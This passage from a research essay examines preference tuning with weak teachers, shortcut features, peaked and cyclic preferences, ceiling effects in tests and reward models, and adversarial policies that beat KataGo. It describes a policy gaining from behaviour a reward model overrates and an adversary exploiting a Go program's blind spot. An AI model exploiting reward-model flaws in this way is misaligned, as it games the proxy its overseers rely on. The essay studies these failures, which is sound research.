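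This works well because the teachers share a mistake, and subtraction removes most of it. They disagree on only 11% of inputs, and the better teacher is right in all of those cases. If the weaker teacher instead relies on the fourth feature, with weights (0.28, 0, 0, 0.96), its accuracy is unchanged, but the teachers disagree on 45% of inputs and the better one is right in only 63% of those cases. The update direction becomes (0.32, 0, 0.8, −0.96), in which the errors are much larger than the useful part. The student's accuracy peaks at 79.8% near λ = 0.09, falls to 71.6% by λ = 1, and with unlimited training approaches 58.0%, which is below the accuracy of both teachers.

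Training works best at an intermediate length because it helps the student immediately, while the harm from the teachers' errors builds up later. The student's weight on the feature that matters grows in proportion to λ from the first step, which makes its old mistake relatively less important. The teachers' errors also grow in proportion to λ, but they are at right angles to the student's weights, so their squares add to the student's squared error. These errors therefore have almost no effect while λ is small, but they dominate as it grows.

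The theorem's condition, C1, determines whether the first steps help:

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ (e₀ · e_Δ) > 0

Here α₀, α_c and α_r are the cosines of the student, better teacher and weaker teacher with the truth. The first term, the useful signal, is the gap between the teachers multiplied by a measure of the student's room for improvement. In both examples it is 0.32 × 0.36, or about 0.12. The second term measures how much the teachers' errors line up with the student's. The vector e₀ is the part of the student's weights perpendicular to the truth, and e_Δ is the same part of v. They do not overlap in either example, so the second term is zero.

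The condition can fail if the better teacher makes the same mistake as the student. If the better teacher has weights (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and the weaker teacher keeps its original weights, the overlap is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and κ is about −0.27, so training harms the student from the start. If instead the weaker teacher shares the student's mistake, with weights (0.28, 0.96, 0, 0), and the better teacher keeps its original weights, κ rises to about 0.58 and the student learns to avoid its mistake.

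If κ is positive and there are enough features, the theorem guarantees that training for a suitable length will, with high probability, improve the student. With many features, two random error directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the second term tends to be small. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and random teachers with 70% and 60%, having more than 2,000 features is enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

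The guaranteed improvement can be very small, though. If all the errors in that case are at right angles to one another, the student improves only from 80.0% to 80.2%, even with the best length of training. By contrast, the language model in the Tülu 3 experiment gained 6.2 points on its benchmarks. Models of the same family may share many mistakes, as the first pair of teachers did, which would allow larger gains, but the theorem does not test this explanation.

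### Averaging mistakes away

A student can also beat its teachers without any ranking, as the chess models of Zhang and colleagues did by always choosing their most probable move. In the researchers' simplest theoretical case, a single expert gives the right answer with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all the answers. With four possible answers and ρ = 0.8, the expert gives the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, so an imitator that always gives the most probable answer is right every time.

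In another case, each expert knows one part of the subject and guesses elsewhere. The guesses are spread over all the answers, while the expert who knows that part favours the right one, so the imitator is again right everywhere. In the chess experiments, most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where a blunder would have badly hurt the player's chances.

Averaging teachers removes the mistakes they make independently, while subtracting one teacher from another removes the mistakes they share but keeps the independent ones. The two methods can be combined by averaging the update directions of several teacher pairs. In the second logistic example, averaging over ten pairs with independent errors would leave the useful part of the update unchanged and divide the squared error by ten, raising the student's best accuracy from 79.8% to 81.9%.

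Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, tried a combination of this kind on language models. They trained a separate set of small weight changes for each pair of weak teachers, then aligned and averaged the changes. On four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3 8B scored 72.5 before this training. The changes from three pairs raised its score to 73.3, 74.7 and 77.2 separately, and to 79.3 when merged. On questions that require searching for information, merging the changes from four pairs raised its score from 50.7 to 58.0, while the best single pair raised it to 53.7.

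In logistic regression, training on all the pairs at once would average them as well as merging does, because each pair adds its own update. But for Qwen3 8B, joint training scored 74.9 on the reasoning benchmarks, below the best pair alone, and training on two pairs in sequence scored 71.0, below the untrained student. Merging therefore had a benefit for language models that the simple theory does not explain.

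### Replications and failures

All seven pairs that Sun and colleagues used in their main tests improved the student on average. They also found two model families for which the method failed. In one of them, ZeroSearch, training the student to prefer the 7B model's answers to the 3B model's lowered its score on a set of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Both models had learned to search using a simulated search engine that made retrieval progressively harder. Sun and colleagues suspect that different simulations led the two models to improve in different ways, so the difference between them was no longer a useful guide for training the student.

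They also checked how often the larger model's answer should be preferred. In most pairs, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness favoured neither. When only one answer was correct, it was the larger model's 85% to 89% of the time on search questions, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning questions. The larger model's answers were still better on average, and the student learned from the reasoning pairs despite their many wrong labels, as the theorem allows.

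*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to Nemotron 8B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Training it to imitate a weak 7B model's answers made it worse at mathematics, but training it to prefer those answers to a 3B model's helped about as much as using checked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. When Lee and colleagues kept the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones and took the chosen ones from progressively better models, Nemotron's mathematics results hardly changed, but its science and programming results kept improving.

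Developers have adopted the method for large open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes answers that were no longer useful for imitation but became useful again when paired with much worse ones. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, so the gap was large and the chosen answers were not especially weak. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how preference tuning on the same data at first made Instella-MoE less accurate. This model sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks and normally adjusts itself to use them all equally often. Preference tuning helped once the developers switched these adjustments off.

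Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) ran the most critical test in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with preference data in which many models had written the answers and a language model had judged them. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. They tried five such pairs of models, as well as answers from nine models ranked by the models' benchmark scores, without judging individual answers. The table gives each student's average change in points over seven benchmarks.

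| Student | One pair (average of five) | Nine models, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Curci and colleagues attribute the poor results of single pairs to shortcuts. If the larger model uses some feature of style in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, then someone who looks only at that feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

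1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose the larger model's answer is always the chosen one, and the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers while the smaller one uses them in 30%. Picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, then finds the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the chosen answer still always comes from the model that uses bullet points more often. When the pairs come from many models, the answer from the model that uses bullet points more often is sometimes rejected.

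The data contained such shortcuts. The larger Qwen3 and Gemma models wrote the longer answer in more than 80% of pairs. The OLMo pairs had almost no difference in length, but a simple classifier could partly tell the two models' mathematics answers apart from formatting alone, and could do so perfectly for another pair of models. Students trained on answers from a single pair of models also became much better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones than students trained on the judged data, yet improved less on the benchmarks. This evidence is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the shortcuts and train again. The nine-model data supports their account, but training on it recovers only part of the loss.

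The conflict with the results of Geng and colleagues remains open. The original prompts did not suit every student, but that cannot explain the conflict, because OLMo 2 1B, the model the data was built for, gained 4.80 points from the judged answers and lost 0.14 on average from single pairs. However, Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best. In that pair, the larger model's answers were slightly shorter than the smaller one's, so a student could not have succeeded simply by writing more.

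### New ability or ability drawn out

A student's benchmark score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Giving the model several attempts at each problem before and after training can help distinguish the two. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports such a comparison for models that write logical arguments a computer can check. The 4B model solved 7,213 problems at least once both before and after preference tuning, 25 others only afterwards, and 8 only before. The clearest gains were in how reliably it solved problems and in the quality of its reasoning. The preference data did not necessarily come from weak teachers, so these results are evidence about preference tuning in general.

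Several results with weak pairs also suggest that the training mostly draws out ability the model already has. Lee and colleagues' student models improved at programming although all their training problems were mathematical, so the pairs cannot have taught them much about programming. Selecting just 1,000 pairs with large differences in reasoning quality raised scores on hard mathematics by up to 2.3 points. The plateau that Geng and colleagues observed fits this explanation, since better teachers would stop helping once the student was using most of what it already knew.

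In another experiment, Lee and colleagues paired answers from a single 4B model according to whether they were correct. The student started at about 71.1% in mathematics. It reached 73.0% when trained to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, and 71.9% when both answers were wrong. Training it to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones also produced a small gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But the preferred incorrect answers did not necessarily contain better reasoning, so part of the gain may have come from some other effect of the training. Training on reversed pairs lowered scores in Geng and colleagues' study, so the direction of the preference does matter in some settings.

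In the search experiments, training drew out two abilities the student already had, changing how often it used them. Before training, Qwen3 8B checked its information in 57% of its attempts and adapted its searches to what it had found in 24%. Training with one pair of teachers raised checking to 76% but lowered adaptive searching to 15%. Training with another pair raised adaptive searching to 89% but lowered checking to 5%. Sun and colleagues merged the two sets of changes, which gave 61% for checking and 57% for adaptive searching.

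None of this rules out a model gaining new abilities. The taxonomy of Abreu and colleagues leaves out what they call skill discovery, in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had. A learner that trains only on fixed pairs has little opportunity for this because it never tests answers of its own. The game players trained with T-REX did try new actions, which is how the Q\*bert player found its trick. Language models can do the same in a later stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Curci and colleagues note, citing the work on Olmo 3, that preference tuning gives a better starting point for that stage than imitation alone.

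## One scale or several, and whether more stays better

A language model trained on fixed pairs learns which direction to change in, but the pairs may not specify how far it should go. The bold-heading experiment mentioned earlier shows what happens when they don't.

### Three headings preferred to two

Geng and colleagues took prompts from the Tülu 3 collection and added a request for bolded sections. Llama 3.2 3B wrote the training answers, with instructions to include an exact number of these sections, and a program checked the counts. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples. The table gives the average number of bold headings the model wrote on new prompts.

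| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with nine headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with two headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of headings, and the result is a success by that measure. The model learned from examples with at most three headings to write 27 times as many. But the result is a failure for readers who use headings to navigate an answer. In a printed sample, an answer about a graph theory problem went from 5 headings to 89, with nearly every word in bold, including "of" and "to".

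The 81.1 comes from the training setting that did best on held-out prompts, out of several the researchers tried. If that was the setting that produced the most headings, as their definition of quality suggests, gentler settings would have overshot less. Imitation also overshot, from nine headings to 24.6, so preference tuning is not the only cause of overshooting.

A simple model shows why the pairs set no stopping point. Suppose that the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and that training can only multiply its average by some factor m. If we ignore the adjustment for answer length, the score of an answer with three headings exceeds that of an answer with two by β ln m, so the loss is

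−log σ(β ln m)

The loss keeps falling as m grows. A reader who wants eight headings needs m = 1.36, but m = 13.7, which gives 81.1 headings, has a lower loss. In this model, m depends on the length and speed of training, not on how many headings the reader wants.

### Traits with a best level

*Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett, 2026) sets out three assumptions of standard test models: the chance of a correct answer always rises with the trait being measured, that chance depends on no other trait, and answers to different items are independent once the trait is fixed. Psychologists call models that make the first assumption dominance models. They suit arithmetic, where more ability never makes a correct answer less likely.

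In the 1950s, the psychologist Clyde Coombs developed a different model for tastes and attitudes. It places people and options in the same space, as Tversky (1992) describes in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his former teacher. Each person has an ideal point in that space and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If voters and candidates are on a line from left to right, a voter in the middle prefers central candidates to those at either end.

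If we fold the line at a voter's ideal point, the candidates appear along it in that voter's order of preference. Coombs's unfolding method recovers the line that voters share from their many rankings. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, but fixed positions on a line allow at most seven of them. This is because a ranking changes only when the ideal point crosses the midpoint between two candidates, and there are six midpoints.

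Unfolding also gives some information about distances. Suppose candidates A, B, C and D stand in that order from left to right. A voter who prefers B to C has an ideal point to the left of the midpoint between B and C. If the same voter prefers D to A, the ideal point is also to the right of the midpoint between A and D. Both can hold only if C and D are closer together than A and B. A voter to the left of all four candidates ranks them from left to right whatever the distances between them, so that ranking gives no information about those distances. The same is true of every ranking of weak behaviour if the ideal lies beyond the best example.

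Coombs explained peaks by two principles, which Tversky quotes as "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate". Headings make an answer easier to search, but each one helps less than the one before, while the clutter grows faster and faster. Coombs worked out the theory with George Avrunin. According to the abstract of their 1977 paper, in *Publications of George Avrunin*, a single peak is inevitable with one component, quite likely with two, and "must be contrived" with three or more. The quality of an essay or a robot's run has many components, so it may rise, fall and rise again.

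A more-is-better model can also miss a peak that is in the data. Tay and Ng (2018), in *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, review studies of whether job performance declines among the most conscientious employees. Just under half of the studies in an earlier review had found such a curve, all of them with more-is-better scoring. On data from consulting firms, ideal-point scoring found a curve for every measure of performance, while two versions of more-is-better scoring found one for 37.5% and 75% of the measures. But ideal-point scoring also produced false curves in simulations where more really was better, and some studies have found no practical difference between the two methods.

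### Rankings taken below the peak

Suppose a reader's ideal is eight headings, and a researcher asks them to compare answers with zero to five. The reader prefers the larger number in all fifteen pairs, as would someone who always wants more. By the midpoint rule, these comparisons show only that the ideal is above 4.5, the midpoint of the two highest counts, so ideals of 5, 8 and 500 all give the same ranking.

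Upsets can help a little. Suppose one reader values n headings at 1.6n − 0.1n² logits, where the first term is the benefit and the second is the harm from clutter. This value peaks at eight headings. For a second reader, the first heading is worth 1.5 logits and each further heading is worth five-sixths as much as the one before, so the total value never falls. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each reader picks the larger number of headings.

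| Headings | Ideal of eight | Always wants more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 1 or 2 | 79% | 78% |
| 2 or 3 | 75% | 74% |
| 3 or 4 | 71% | 70% |
| 4 or 5 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 or 12 | 33% | 93% |

Distinguishing these readers by the first five rows would take thousands of judgements of each pair, but about ten judgements of the last pair would usually be enough.

The extra example has to lie well past the peak. The reader whose ideal is eight headings still prefers ten to five, because ten is closer to eight. If we assume only that preference has a single peak, and not that it depends on distance from the peak, then a reader who prefers five to twelve has a peak below twelve, while a preference for twelve shows only that the peak is above five.

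Headings are easy to test because anyone can write an answer with twelve of them. To test the cup robot, someone would first have to suspect that speed helps only up to a point, and then drive the robot faster than in any of the recordings.

Length is a more realistic case than headings. When GPT-4o labelled the answers of the two small Qwen models, the student wrote answers about 200 characters longer than when the larger model's answer was always preferred, and it did worse on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects for length. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's known preference for longer answers was responsible. They also read through pairs from the two models and found that the better answers were better in different ways. Some were correct where the others were wrong, some had more detail, and some showed reasoning where the others gave only a result. More correctness is always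 an improvement, but more detail and reasoning can become tedious.

### A scale that changes its make-up

A score can also keep rising while what it measures changes. Suppose a school's lower mathematics test is 90% arithmetic and 10% algebra, and its upper test is 20% arithmetic and 80% algebra. One teacher raises pupils' arithmetic scores by ten points, and another raises their algebra scores by ten. On the lower test, the first teacher's pupils gain 9 points and the second's gain 1. On the upper test, they gain 2 and 8. The tests therefore rank the teachers in opposite orders, although both are called mathematics tests.

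Test researchers call this construct shift. Martineau (2006), in *Distorting Value Added*, showed mathematically that it can make effective teachers look ineffective when their pupils are outside the range that the grade's test measures well. Earlier teachers' work can also be attributed to later ones. Even parts of a single test can give different results. The National Research Council's *Getting Value Out of Value-Added* (2010) describes a comparison, in a large school district, of the procedures and problem-solving parts of one mathematics test. Estimates of teachers' effects based on one part generally had low correlations with those based on the other.

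The shift is not inevitable. *Validation of longitudinal achievement constructs* (2014) cites work by Wang and Jiao, who found that one test kept measuring the same thing across grades. *Developmental Change in Associations Between Mental Health and Academic Ability Across Grades* reports separate one-trait models for tests from grade 1 to grade 12. Most fitted well, scoring above 0.90 on an index where 1 is perfect, though grade 10 reached only 0.86. But a good fit at each level does not rule out a shift, because a pure arithmetic test and a pure algebra test would each fit a one-trait model while measuring different traits. Questions shared between tests can show how well the scales join.

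Weak essays may differ mainly in spelling and grammar, while strong ones all have good grammar and differ in their arguments. If the essays in a ranking all have equally bad arguments, a reward fitted to that ranking may give argument no weight, just as the parcel ranking did not determine the weight on collisions. Training would then perfect the grammar without improving the arguments. Unlike the reader with too many headings, the judge would never see quality fall, only stop improving.

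Martineau's remedy for schools is to test the upper grade's material in both grades, so that the mix stays constant. The equivalent for essays is to have judges compare weak essays on the strength of their arguments. This works only if we know what will matter at the higher level and the weak essays differ enough in that quality to be ranked.

### Preferences that go in circles

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no score can match all three choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. Even a careful judge can choose this way. Suppose three answers have the following marks for accuracy, clarity and brevity, and of any two, the judge prefers the one that is better on most counts.

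| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose answer A beats answer B on accuracy and brevity, B beats answer C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. If raters choose the answer that wins on two criteria in 70% of the comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Training on that score doesn't favour any of the three answers, even though raters had a favourite in each pair.

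A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. If three judges rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The economist Duncan Black showed that this cannot happen if every voter's preferences have a single peak along the same line. Such judges can have different favourites and still produce a consistent majority ranking, though the majority's favourite may be far from what some of them want.

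### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

Game ratings rest on the same assumption, because they place every player on a single scale. The assumption seemed safe for the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) recount in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that other researchers had argued that cycles become rarer in such games as players get stronger. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

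They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

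The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat any opponent.

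Bradley–Terry scores fail badly on such results. Suppose an amateur beats the adversary 95% of the time, a lead of 2.94 logits, and the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time, a lead of 3.48. The leads add up to 6.42 logits, so the model predicts that the amateur will beat KataGo in 99.8% of games, but the amateur would almost always lose. One can still rank the three by their average results against a set of opponents, but the order depends on which opponents are included.

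KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test against the retrained program. After further training, a new version of the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them:

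- **More practice on ring positions.** KataGo had continued this training for another year. A new adversary still won 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Another used a different trick against a slightly earlier version, inducing it to give away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.
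- **A different kind of network.** The researchers trained a Go program on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. It lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary.

Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but small changes in the shape of the ring, which hardly matter to a human player, overcame the defence. They suggest that training on many more attacks, or with other methods of self-play, might still succeed.

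A policy that trains against a fixed reward model is in much the same position as the adversary that beat KataGo, since it gains from any behaviour that the reward model rates too highly. KataGo's estimates were accurate for the positions that ordinary play produces, and the adversary won by steering the game into other positions.

### What the data can test

A researcher can look for cycles only if the data could contain them. Someone who puts twelve runs in order has already ruled them out, and so has a judge who gives every answer a mark. Finding a cycle requires separate comparisons of A with B, B with C, and A with C. Random errors also produce cycles. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, a single round of the three comparisons will form a circle in 11% of cases even though the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Under that model, however, the two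 directions of the circle are equally likely:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.056

If circles in one direction clearly outnumber those in the other, no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits.

Psychometricians can test whether a questionnaire measures a single dimension by splitting its items into two sets and comparing people's scores on them. *Measurement properties of the Swedish version of the Knee Self‐Efficacy Scale* describes one such test. The researchers fitted a single trait, used the pattern in the leftover errors to form the two sets, and scored each person on both. They treat the scale as having one dimension if the two scores differ significantly for no more than 5% of people. For a reward, one could fit separate models to two groups of comparisons and check whether they rank new runs alike. A failed test doesn't always mean there is a second dimension, because a hidden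 peak can look like one. Tay and Ng give the example of people in a middling mood, who agree with both "slightly happy" and "slightly unhappy", so the two ends of a single scale no longer look like opposites.

Disagreement between judges can reveal a peak before the average does. Suppose some readers want three headings and others want eight. Within the recorded range, the first group will prefer the smaller number once both options exceed three, which shows that at least some people have a best number of headings. When all judges agree, their ideals may be the same, or may all lie above the range.

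Passing these tests on weak behaviour supports the fitted reward only for similar behaviour. A reward for speed would pass every test on the cup robot's slow runs but fail at speeds where the cups tip over. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness until a program was trained specifically to beat KataGo.

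## Ceiling effects

Even if quality lies on a single scale and more of it is always better, a measurement can fail to separate the best performances from good ones. Testers call this a ceiling effect. The cause may be the questions, the available marks or the person judging, and fixing one of these does not fix the others.

### Tests, rating scales and judges

A test has a ceiling when it contains too few hard items. A pupil who knows algebra and a pupil who has just learned to multiply may both get full marks on a page of single-digit sums, though harder questions would separate them.

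A rating scale has a ceiling when its top mark covers too wide a range. A reader may see that one essay is better than another and still give both five stars, because five is the maximum. Psychometricians treat each step of such a scale much like an item with its own difficulty. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (Angelelli, Oliva et al., 2025) uses such a model for a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7. The log-odds that someone answers above step h are γ(θ − βₕ), where θ is the person's trait, βₕ is the difficulty of getting past that step and γ is the steepness. Someone whose trait is far above the difficulty of the last step nearly always gives the top answer.

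A judge has reached a ceiling when better work no longer looks better to them. For example, a reader who can't follow either of two proofs may find them equally convincing. Only a more capable judge, or help for the current one, can fix this, because adding stars to the rating scale doesn't help the reader tell the proofs apart.

Forced choices can show whether tied ratings come from a limit of the scale or of the readers' judgment. Suppose readers give two essays five stars each, and we then ask them which is better. If 90% pick the same essay, they could see a difference that the scale didn't let them record. If they split evenly, the essays may be equally good or the readers may be unable to tell them apart, and asking the same readers again won't settle which.

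### What one item reveals

The Rasch model shows how quickly a ceiling in a test sets in. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let P be the chance of a right answer. The log-likelihood of an ability θ is then

x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)

and its slope with respect to θ is x − P. This slope is the push that one answer gives to the estimate of θ. If P is 0.99, a right answer pushes the estimate up by only 0.01, and the answer is nearly always right. The average squared push is

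P(1 − P)² + (1 − P)P² = P(1 − P)

Statisticians call this quantity the item's Fisher information. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

| Ability minus difficulty, in logits | Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
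| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 21 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 |

A test whose items are five logits too easy for a pupil therefore needs about 38 times as many items as one matched to the pupil's ability. Zhu and colleagues' bound gave a factor of 1,400 for the same gap because it allows for the worst case. A pupil who makes no mistakes has an infinite estimate, as did the recording that never lost.

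Faulty items make matters worse. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, use a model with a guessing rate c and a highest possible success rate d:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Suppose c is 0 and a is 1, but one attempt in twenty fails for reasons unrelated to ability, so d is 0.95 instead of 1. At five logits above the item's difficulty, the information falls from 0.0066 to 0.00075. A mistake by a very able candidate would normally be rare and informative, but now it probably has nothing to do with ability.

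The same calculation gives a different result for a judge's ceiling. When a judge can't tell two answers apart, each wins half the time and P(1 − P) is 0.25, its highest value. But P(1 − P) measures information about how good an answer looks to the judge, which is g(q) for an answer of true quality q. To get the information about q itself, we multiply by g′(q)². Above the judge's ceiling g is flat, so g′(q) and the information about q are both zero.

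When a judge cannot tell which of two answers is better and picks each about equally often, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the choices will not reveal the judge's ceiling. The fit gives the two answers equal scores with narrow error bars, and collecting more choices makes the bars narrower. At a test's ceiling, by contrast, error bars widen, which makes them a useful warning.

### Ceilings in school tests

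Suppose the maximum mark on a test is 85, and two teachers each raise every pupil's true score by 10. The first teacher's pupils start with true scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and their average mark rises by 6.25. The second teacher's pupils start at 80, 85, 90 and 95, and their average mark rises by 1.25. The second teacher seems one-fifth as effective because that teacher's pupils started out stronger.

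Many American states test whether pupils reach a minimum standard, using tests with few hard items. To measure how much this distorts estimates of teachers' effects, Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Value-Added to What?*, imposed ceilings on a test that had none. They took the mathematics scores of about 30,000 fourth-grade pupils in San Diego and estimated how much each of 596 teachers had added, allowing for the pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds. They then lowered every score above a cap to that cap and estimated the teachers' effects again.

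| Percentile at which the cap begins | Skewness of the scores | Correlation with estimates from uncapped scores |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.17 | – |
| 90th | −0.25 | 0.98 |
| 75th | −0.64 | 0.94 |
| 50th | −1.31 | 0.85 |
| 33rd | −2.00 | 0.77 |

Skewness measures how lopsided the scores are, and it becomes negative when they bunch at the top. Koedel and Betts use it to detect a ceiling. Small gains among high scorers are a more obvious sign, but they also occur without a ceiling because pupils who did well partly by luck tend to fall back the next year.

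Mild ceilings, like that of Florida's fourth-grade test in 2007 (skewness −0.55), hardly mattered. The Texas test of 2002 had a skewness of −2.08, slightly beyond the most severe cap in the table. Under that cap, only 49% to 56% of the teachers in the top fifth stayed there, depending on the statistical model, and 14% to 17% of the original top fifth fell below the 60th percentile. Better-qualified teachers and those in more advantaged schools tended to drop in the rankings.

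The effect of the cap was barely visible in one common summary measure. A teacher one standard deviation above average raised scores by 0.24 standard deviations without a cap and by 0.23 under the most severe cap, because the cap had reduced the differences between teachers and between pupils by about the same proportion. A developer who rescales a reward model's scores to a standard spread could miss a ceiling in the same way.

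The reassuring results for mild ceilings don't carry over to reward extrapolation. The estimate of a teacher's effect averages over many pupils, most of whom score below a mild cap, and San Diego's schools mixed strong and weak pupils fairly well. Koedel and Betts expect larger changes where schools sort pupils more strongly. Training against a reward model is an extreme case, because it moves all of a policy's behaviour towards the top of the scale.

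Statistical corrections can recover part of the loss. A tobit model assumes that a pupil who scores at the cap would have scored at least that much without it. In a simplified analysis that estimated the effects of schools instead of teachers, the model raised the correlation under the most severe cap from 0.78 to 0.90. But it requires knowing where the cap lies, and real ceilings are often soft, with marks tapering off before the maximum. Under a severe ceiling, some teachers also have no pupils below the cap, so the model cannot estimate their effects. Koedel and Betts advise finding a different test.

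Testers often give very able pupils a test written for older ones, a practice called above-level testing. In 1972 the psychologist Julian Stanley began giving the SAT, an American university entrance test, to mathematically gifted pupils of about 13. If a pupil is five logits above the items on the usual test, a test four logits harder gives about 30 times as much information per item. Adaptive tests go further by choosing each new item to suit the current estimate of the pupil's ability.

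### Reward models at high scores

As training improves a language model's answers, its reward model has to score answers that are better than those it learned from. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their reward models, which they called preference models, became less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a lack of data there. To fix this, they had crowd workers compare answers from the latest trained model, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new language model. They repeated this about once a week.

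Fresh comparisons help, perhaps because they increase P(1 − P). If workers compare a new model's answer with a much weaker old one, the new answer nearly always wins, so the choice provides little information. Two answers from the new model are usually closer in quality. The reward also has to extrapolate less, as with the ratings that R4 collects during training. However, the method does not address a ceiling in the judges and, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chasing the Tail*, it is costly and slow.

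### Why errors at the top cost most

Zhang's group asked which errors in a reward model do the most harm. Let r\* be an answer's true quality and r = f(r\*) the score that a reward model, the proxy, gives it. Developers usually train a language model to raise r while paying a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best policy under this arrangement gives an answer y the probability

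π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Their theorem makes two simplifying assumptions. The true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an answer's quality is also the share of the starting model's answers that it beats. The proxy's scores are spread in the same way, so the proxy can put answers in the wrong order but can't bunch them together. Under these assumptions, the distance that training moves the model depends only on β and not on the proxy's errors. The average true quality after training is

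∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of answers to which the proxy gives the score u. The exponential is a weight on each score. At β = 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest proxy scores has 63% of the total weight, while the lowest tenth has less than 0.01%.

Zhang and colleagues compared proxies that reverse the order of some share of the best answers with proxies that reverse the order of some share of the worst. The table gives the formula's values when that share is one half. Each figure is the chance that the trained model's answer beats one from the starting model.

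| Penalty β | Correct proxy | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.7% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| 0.25 | 76.9% | 75.0% | 63.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 52.0% |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy's errors among the worst answers stop mattering because the trained model no longer produces them. If the proxy makes errors among the best answers, training helps at first but then reverses most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly comes close to the ideal result once training has moved the model a moderate distance.

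A ceiling does less harm than a reversal. If the proxy gives the best half of the answers the same score, training keeps those answers in their original proportions, and the win rate can approach 75% but never exceed it. If only the best tenth are tied, the limit is 95%.

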